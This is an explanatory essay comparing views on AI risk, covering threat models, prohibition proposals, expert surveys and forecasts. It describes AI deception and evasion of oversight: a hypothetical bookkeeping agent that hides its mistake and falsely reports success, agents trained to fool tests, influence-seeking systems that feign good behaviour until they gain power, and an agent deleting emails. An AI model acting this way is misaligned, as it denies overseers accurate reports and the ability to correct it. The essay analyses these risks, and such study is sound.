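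Governments might respond quickly to AI that can hack. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts intense pressure on them to step in if AI masters cyberwarfare, and suggests that some rules may then be in place by the time AI masters bioweapon production. But the same pressure would make it harder to pause AI development, because Americans would not want China's automated hackers to get ahead of their own. A frightened government could therefore give authority to an AI that is good at hacking, even if the AI hasn't attacked anyone.

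## Which dangers and defences does each view put first?

People who hold the superintelligence view worry most about a misaligned AI taking over, so they favour alignment research and strict limits on who may build the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do to one another with AI. They favour defences spread across society, and they want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it too. Some policies therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. Other threat models fall between the two views, and most require much less than a superintelligence.

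### A deceptive AI, seen two ways

Suppose testers give a new AI agent a bookkeeping task. The agent makes a mistake, deletes the record of it and reports that everything went well. The testers find the missing record in a backup.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who hold the superintelligence view see such deception as a "ticking time bomb". On this view, the testers caught this agent because it was clumsy. A superintelligence would easily defeat their checks and behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending.

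Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it routinely and can use other AI systems to look for lies. If these checks miss something, ordinary safeguards such as a company's financial controls may still limit the damage.

Both sides would try to train the deception out of the agent, but they would expect different results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are deceptive and a test catches 90 of them. If retraining makes all 90 honest, only the 10 the test missed are still deceptive. If it makes half of the 90 honest and teaches the other half to fool the test, 55 are still deceptive. In both cases all 1,000 agents pass the test, so the developers cannot tell from the test which case they are in.

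Developers could find out by using a second test that they never use in training, because it would catch more agents in the second case. That makes the engineering approach reasonable for today's systems, as long as developers keep such tests out of training. The approach becomes less dependable as agents get better at recognising tests, since an agent that recognises both could fool both. The bookkeeping example therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether detection will improve as fast as the ability to deceive.

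### What each view ranks highest

MIRI's research scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. They rank an AI takeover first because people could recover from most other harms but not from extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the danger of a hostile machine well below harms that don't require one. These include job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy. If AI is a normal technology, they think these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests. The Industrial Revolution led to harsh working conditions and exploitation in a similar way.

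Accidents don't require advanced AI either. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

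People can correct such faults once they notice them, but some harms are much harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see what happened and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so their general confidence that society can learn from its mistakes is better justified for AI that drives cars than for AI that shapes opinions.

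### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation or research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which more measurements removed. An estimated 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet.

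One objection is that uncertainty is no reason to set a risk aside. Before the new measurements, YR4 was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2% chance of the same disaster. But when research can settle whether a danger is real, waiting may be better. Suppose a complete defence costs C, the disaster would cause a loss of L, and the chance that the danger is real is 2%. If the answer will come in time to build the defence, waiting has an expected loss of 0.02C. If it will come too late, waiting has an expected loss of 0.02L, so building the defence now is better if L is more than 50 times C.

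Astronomers could keep watching the asteroid YR4 from a safe distance. AI researchers may not be able to study superintelligence as safely, because the most informative evidence about whether it would turn against people might come from building it. Like the risk of nuclear war, the risk from superintelligence also depends on future decisions, such as how carefully companies test their systems.

The history of climate science shows that a "speculative" risk is not necessarily unlikely. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that leading scientists disagreed about human-caused warming in the early twentieth century because they believed different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. For decades, climate change was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, and it turned out to be real.

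Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks, including speculative ones, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy. They object to policies that rest on multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody has comparable data or models for an AI catastrophe, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of the policies are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely.

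This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it does not favour inaction, because a government that declines to restrict AI is also relying on a probability it cannot calculate.

### Losing control without a superintelligence

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that starts with ordinary, useful AI. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but it cannot learn in the same way whether Alice's victory would help create the kind of society Bob wants. An AI working for the police could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and one working for a company could raise profits by manipulating customers.

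At first people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to help with the corrections, and they train that AI on measurable goals too. People really get richer for a while, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's story adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well during training because doing so earns them more responsibility. If developers promote the systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Eventually a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which causes others to fail. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because they have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. Small failures could warn people in advance, but if people fix each one promptly, they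 may never see one big enough to persuade them to pay for an expensive solution.

The AIs in this story don't have to be individually superintelligent, but there must be many of them and they must run much of the economy and government. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to handing all the work to 100 billion employees, who together are much more powerful than humanity and could stop people from taking the work back. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory, before companies have deployed the systems widely.

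The first half of the story is easier to believe because institutions already favour goals they can measure. The second half depends on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how often it does.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power. Its main claim is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income and their influence over what companies make. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to care what workers want. It also has less to fear from workers if machines replace the police and soldiers who might refuse its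 orders.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful one could survive without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. Suppose people control 99% of an economy and their part grows by 2% a year, while the 1% that AI systems control grows by 10%. After about 61 years, people control half of the economy, although they are more than three times as rich as at the start. They might see little reason to object until they no longer had the power to do so.

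Using one institution to repair another can make matters worse. If the government shares out the profits from AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Aligning each AI with its user would not be enough to prevent this, because users are under pressure to replace people. For example, a company that insists on human oversight may lose to competitors that don't.

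This threat model requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, which is close to strong AGI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also question whether people become unnecessary. They expect that when automation makes a task cheap, people will move to tasks machines cannot yet do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sums to do, and AI may take over that part too.

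Their best historical evidence is that governments that live on oil revenue tend to become less responsive to citizens. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens, but no country has tested whether they can survive when it hardly depends on them at all.

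### Collapse, incompetence and cheap weapons

Philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe could also come from many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative kind, lesser disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

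Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

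Accumulated weakness could matter more than the size of the trigger because each failure can cause others. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) failures, counting the first, as long as R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, failures can continue until little is left to fail. A cyberattack that might be only a nuisance in a healthy society could therefore be disastrous in a fragile one.

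No AI in this scenario has to surpass humans in general ability. Its weak point is the claim that society could not recover, since civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but the world recovered from it, so it gives little support to the claim that recovery would be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities resemble Kasirzadeh's, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also worry less about attackers and more about where ordinary capitalism is heading.

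A 2026 post by Kendiukhov on the forum LessWrong, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, begins with the weaknesses of the people in charge. Kendiukhov asks whether an AI only slightly better than people in the relevant fields could defeat an incompetent civilisation, whereas most takeover stories involve a brilliant AI facing a fairly competent civilisation. A government might order a company to switch off its safety measures because they hurt competitiveness. Companies might reject an alignment technique because it adds 2% to their costs. Some people might openly help a hostile AI because they agreed with its goals or profited from them.

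Kendiukhov supports this with real mishaps. At OpenAI, a bug reversed a reward signal, so training encouraged the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, an alignment director connected an AI agent to a real email account and had to run to a computer to stop it from deleting messages.

These stories are good evidence that experts make simple mistakes, but weaker evidence about how governments would respond to an AI that had killed people, since Kendiukhov chose them for being embarrassing and the damage was small. Limited AI would also give people more chances to recover. One commenter noted that a disaster could end the danger by wrecking the chip factories and laboratories that AI development needs, while leaving many people alive.

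Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, and that it is a mistake to concentrate on whether AI will escape human control. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end humanity and are cheap and easy to make. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the claim that such technologies are possible. Nobody knows of one yet, but some people would use one if it were found. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, and Nielsen fears that AI could supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked.

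If n people can each use such a weapon, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.001% with ten people and about 63% with a million, so the world could be in grave danger even if almost everyone had good intentions.

The risk therefore remains even if one doubts that an AI will go rogue. Nielsen argues that alignment research may even increase it. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and its success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Armed forces and criminals can adapt the same methods to their aims.

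Nielsen's talk assumes superintelligence, but his argument would also apply to a narrower AI that made one such weapon easy to build. He thinks the best counterargument is that society usually responds to new dangers as they appear, with laws, policing and screening of dangerous materials. He expects these defences to work in the short term but then fail as AI outpaces institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same defences with more confidence, partly because a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

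The table compares how much capability each threat model needs, and whether it would help if every AI did what its user intended.

| Threat model | Capability needed | Would aligning each AI with its user prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Many systems that outdo people at reaching measurable goals and run much of society | Largely |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Able to replace people in nearly every role | No |
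| Kasirzadeh | Strong at particular tasks, such as hacking or persuasion | Only in part, since people misuse many of the systems |
| *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* | Slightly above human level in the relevant fields | Mostly, if companies and governments bothered to do it |
| Nielsen | Enough to make a catastrophic weapon cheap and easy to build | No, and it might hasten the danger |

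### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

The charge that focusing on extinction is a distraction became prominent in 2023, after hundreds of experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in the magazine Noema that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers cannot study everything. They argued that making extinction a priority would therefore draw effort away from addressing surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. They also warned that it could produce the wrong rules, since limits on open release might make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

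They compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI would need people until mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping were all automated, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

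The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% does not need an infinite loss to justify a large effort. The point about warning is stronger, because no present economy could run without people. But it does not rule out a human-made catastrophe of the kind Nielsen fears, or an AI that gains political control long before it can do without human workers.

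Kasirzadeh argues instead that the two kinds of risk are not separate. If manipulation, insecurity and distrust can build up into a collapse, work on present harms is also work on existential risk. This is persuasive for measures such as protecting power grids from hackers, but it does not help in choosing between, say, research on controlling a superintelligence and research on biased hiring software, which compete for money and staff.

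Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns is partly an empirical question. US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year after the statement, and dozens became law. That suggests the warnings did not stop ordinary regulation, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

In the 2026 post *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligence, but he objects to the attempt because it could still be harmful.

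### When one defence weakens another

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If superintelligence is near, such policies are attractive because governments can watch a few developers far more easily than thousands. But the policies also give those few developers more power over everyone else.

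Open release has the opposite effects. It weakens monopolies, lets outside researchers study the models and gives defenders the same tools as attackers, but nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work.

They also doubt that nonproliferation is practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable AI, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If the market had only a few models, a flaw in one would affect every product that used it. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictive safety measures can also give AI more power. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to judge whether a request is malicious might let it read the user's search history.

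Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Most of their proposals would be useful on either view. The exceptions include open release and several competing regulators, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

A company that withholds a model can still release it openly later, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. This is a strong argument for delaying the release of a model with a particular dangerous ability. It is a much weaker argument for permanently restricting who may develop AI, because such restrictions could concentrate power, which is also hard to reverse.

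Nielsen's worry about cheap weapons seems to be a reason to restrict access to AI, which fits awkwardly with his view that people should usually build up institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He holds that view because he thinks work that strengthens the companies brings the danger closer. He admits he doesn't know a complete solution.

Limiting what AI systems may do is less divisive than limiting who may build them. Luuk argues that an agent with enough authority can do great harm without much intelligence, so restricting authority is more important than restricting intelligence. In his simulation of digital research, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Its advantage fell to 2.8 times when ten of the steps required slow authorisation. The simulated agents could not forge or evade the authorisation, but a superintelligence might be able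 to.

### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* records the clearest public demand for restriction, made on 22 October 2025. The signatories asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The institute presented the prohibition as compatible with using AI tools to solve major problems.

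The signatories of the call to ban superintelligence included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one requested in a 2023 letter. The list shows that people with different political views are concerned about superintelligence, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is near, since most signatories have no special knowledge of when it might arrive.

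Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, became one of the statement's main critics. He argued against a ban in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, which Shapira transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball's central objection is that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one, so a ban would require an officially approved place to build it, probably under a group of governments. Those governments already have armies and police, so the ban could create the most dangerous concentration of power.

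The objection is strong if only a finished superintelligence can provide the evidence. But regulators often approve a design, such as a nuclear reactor, based on analysis and smaller tests. Supporters of the ban could demand the same for AI and keep the ban in place if the evidence never became good enough. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagreed about whether tests on weaker systems would be informative.

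Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the ban futile and potentially dangerous. The ban would be hard to enforce, partly because the statement does not specify which systems count as superintelligence or as steps towards it. A ban that began only once a system clearly exceeded the best humans might come too late, but one that began earlier would also prohibit research on useful, controllable systems.

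### The case against extraordinary measures

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a further essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified extraordinary action by governments, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

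- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for instance through emergency powers.

They do not reject every such measure. They consider export controls on chips modest and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they warn that serious nonproliferation would lead to ever stricter controls. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

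Advanced chips are a partial exception. A government that controls them can slow the training of the most capable models, although it cannot stop people from running a model that is already public. A delay of a few months can also be useful if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments should use any delay this way.

They use encryption as an example of a restriction that would have been harmful. The American government once limited exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can overestimate a danger and underestimate a benefit. It is weak evidence about a technology that could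 cause an irreversible disaster, which encryption could not.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for resilience comes mostly from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained a great deal from them because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful, and at one stage fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing for them.

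The essay is about people misusing AI, so its arguments largely don't apply to the case for stopping a misaligned superintelligence. They also depend on governments building resilience, which governments have so far done badly. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government's record on resilience is poor, and they warn that if it doesn't improve, governments may be forced into the extraordinary measures the essay opposes.

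## What divides the experts, and what evidence would change their minds?

The best-known supporters of the superintelligence view and of the normal technology view expect the next few years to look much alike. They disagree about what happens once AI matches people at nearly everything, so near-term events do little to settle the argument. Studies of the wider debate have similarly found that people on opposite sides differ mostly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. But AI has already proved wrong one forecast that both camps shared, and *AI 2027* has brought its dates forward sharply.

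### How opinion is spread

In the early 1970s, computer scientists were already divided over the risk of an AI takeover. The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of 549 people replied. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

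The 75% figure depends heavily on who replied. The median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, who sent 42% of the replies, and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. All four groups in the survey thought a takeoff of two years or less unlikely. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, and the most-cited researchers gave 8%.

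Expected dates have moved a great deal since then. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. A similar survey in 2022 gave 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in about one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median date for the full automation of labour in the same surveys moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116. Slow adoption can hardly explain the whole 69-year gap between the two dates, since few employers would ignore a better worker for that long. Many respondents had probably not thought the questions through.

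Newer surveys have also had problems with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. As first published, it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But panellists had actually predicted what share of a panel would choose "rapid" when judging AI progress in 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose it would have answered 23%, even if they thought rapid progress had no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

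The experts on that panel also disagreed widely with one another. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

### Eight weeks of argument

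The Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagreed about extinction worked together to identify why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises their longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The organisers picked people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the groups is wider than the usual spread of opinion.

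| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

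The sceptics expected powerful AI this century as confidently as the concerned group did, but they thought it would take centuries longer to displace people. They also expected killing everyone to remain difficult, few AI systems to develop goals leading to extinction, and society to respond better to the danger.

The groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

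That figure is an average over the answers participants expected, and a surprising answer could do much more. Suppose some event X would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 5%. The present estimate already has to include the chance of a catastrophe that follows X, so

P(X) × 5% ≤ 0.12%, which means P(X) ≤ 2.4%.

A consistent sceptic must therefore think such persuasive evidence very unlikely to appear, though they would still change their mind if it did. This explains why two groups so far apart struggled to find a near-term question that either expected to matter much.

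The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group thought that near-term economic effects or most advances in capability would change its view much, although public debate focuses mostly on these. Both said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Deferring to well-informed peers can be sensible, but it can also delay a group in correcting a shared mistake.

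The groups differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. A commenter under the summary suggested that people concerned about AI need such arguments because they are predicting a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter who has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. It may be only a weak sign, because superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

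### Disputed causes and forecasts

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied public arguments without bringing opponents together. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted the steps of each argument into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

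The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other. They looked for the "root" disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the steps in these arguments but 40% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the steps and 26% of the roots. Claims about present facts were the most common kind of step, at 39%, but made up only 19% of the roots. Claims about values made up 11% of the roots.

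LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, because nobody recovers from an extinction. Their root disagreements include whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether other AIs could make a failure recoverable.

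Across all the interviews, the leading pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, while the leading optimistic argument was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Many optimists therefore reject the premise and don't need to answer the rest of the pessimists' argument.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but the reviewers did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Guests on one podcast are also a narrow sample. Speakers often leave their definitions unstated, which may be why definitions accounted for only about 4% of the root disagreements, although Narayanan and Kapoor's charge that superintelligence is incoherent is partly about how to define it.

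Koçak and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that evidence can settle forecasts and research can test causal claims, whereas a clash of values would need negotiation. This is true of claims about existing AI, but it is less encouraging for claims about a superintelligence, because the most direct test of whether people could control one is to build it.

### What the two camps agreed in 2025

The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. Over two days, participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed. Carlini then brought the two sets of authors together and wrote the first draft of the essay, which makes these shared forecasts:

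- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could match or beat human experts on all the main capability benchmarks that developers were using in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website, and it might still be too unreliable for work where mistakes are very costly.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things and AI unable to discover new science independently.
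- Until strong AGI exists, automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because the remaining parts will hold it back.
- AI will eventually matter at least as much as the internet.

Both camps also agree on several policies. Since nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current ones from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Developers should accept independent audits, publish their safety measures and protect whistleblowers. Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing. Both camps want AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn its weaknesses by using it. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so the public should hear quickly about rapid gains and safety incidents.

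The experts agree less about policy for much more capable AI. *AI 2027* says it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems after rigorous proof that they are safe. Narayanan rejects that future even if alignment succeeds. In the July 2026 talk published by AI as Normal Technology, he said that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy.

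The camps found so little to bet on partly because both expected a fairly ordinary start to 2029. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035, so they too expected this, though "only barely". The camps also draw different conclusions from the same result. If AI outscored every expert on a programming benchmark, the *AI 2027* team would see it as a sign that AI was closer to automating its own development, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say the benchmark was a poor measure of programmers' work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

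Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to write detailed scenarios. In the September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology, they recall that the *AI 2027* authors asked them what 2027 would look like, and they answered that it would be much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they replied that such forecasting is meaningful only to people who already hold the other view. Their position is consistent, but it leaves opponents with few predictions to test.

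Several of the shared forecasts are also too hedged to be proven wrong. For example, if AI books flights perfectly in 2029, that won't disprove a forecast that it might not.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

The forecast about new science was firmer, and it has already failed in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, less than a year after the essay appeared, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. Most readers would count an important new algorithm as new science, and the essay didn't limit "science" to learning about the world through experiments or say that truly independent discovery includes choosing the problem. A defender could argue for either restriction, and the forecast would then still stand. When researchers gave AI agents open-ended questions about AI itself, the agents completed every step, but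 the original authors rejected the results.

Both camps made this mistake, but it is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI 2027* treated much faster progress as plausible from the start, while Narayanan was still arguing in July 2026 that AI was nowhere close to the kind of creativity behind great discoveries.

The forecast that AI research would not speed up dramatically before strong AGI is in doubt. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. If correct, this would contradict the forecast on most readings of "dramatically". But Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up, which supports the forecast.

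The remaining forecasts, which have two or three years left, are holding so far. AI systems have nearly perfect scores on many older benchmarks, their reliability has improved much less than their accuracy, and American productivity growth is unremarkable. On secrecy, METR's access to Anthropic was a step towards what the essay asked for, but Anthropic's heavy redactions were not.

### How each side has revised its views

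In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were later because they also gave some weight to much later dates. They have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Larsen 2031, Lifland 2031 |
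| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2030, Larsen 2033, Lifland 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI can take over all coding at a leading company | Kokotajlo mid-2028 (previously late 2029), Lifland mid-2030 (previously early 2032) |
| August 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers at a leading company | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers at a leading company | All the forecasters: probably during 2027 |
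| November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

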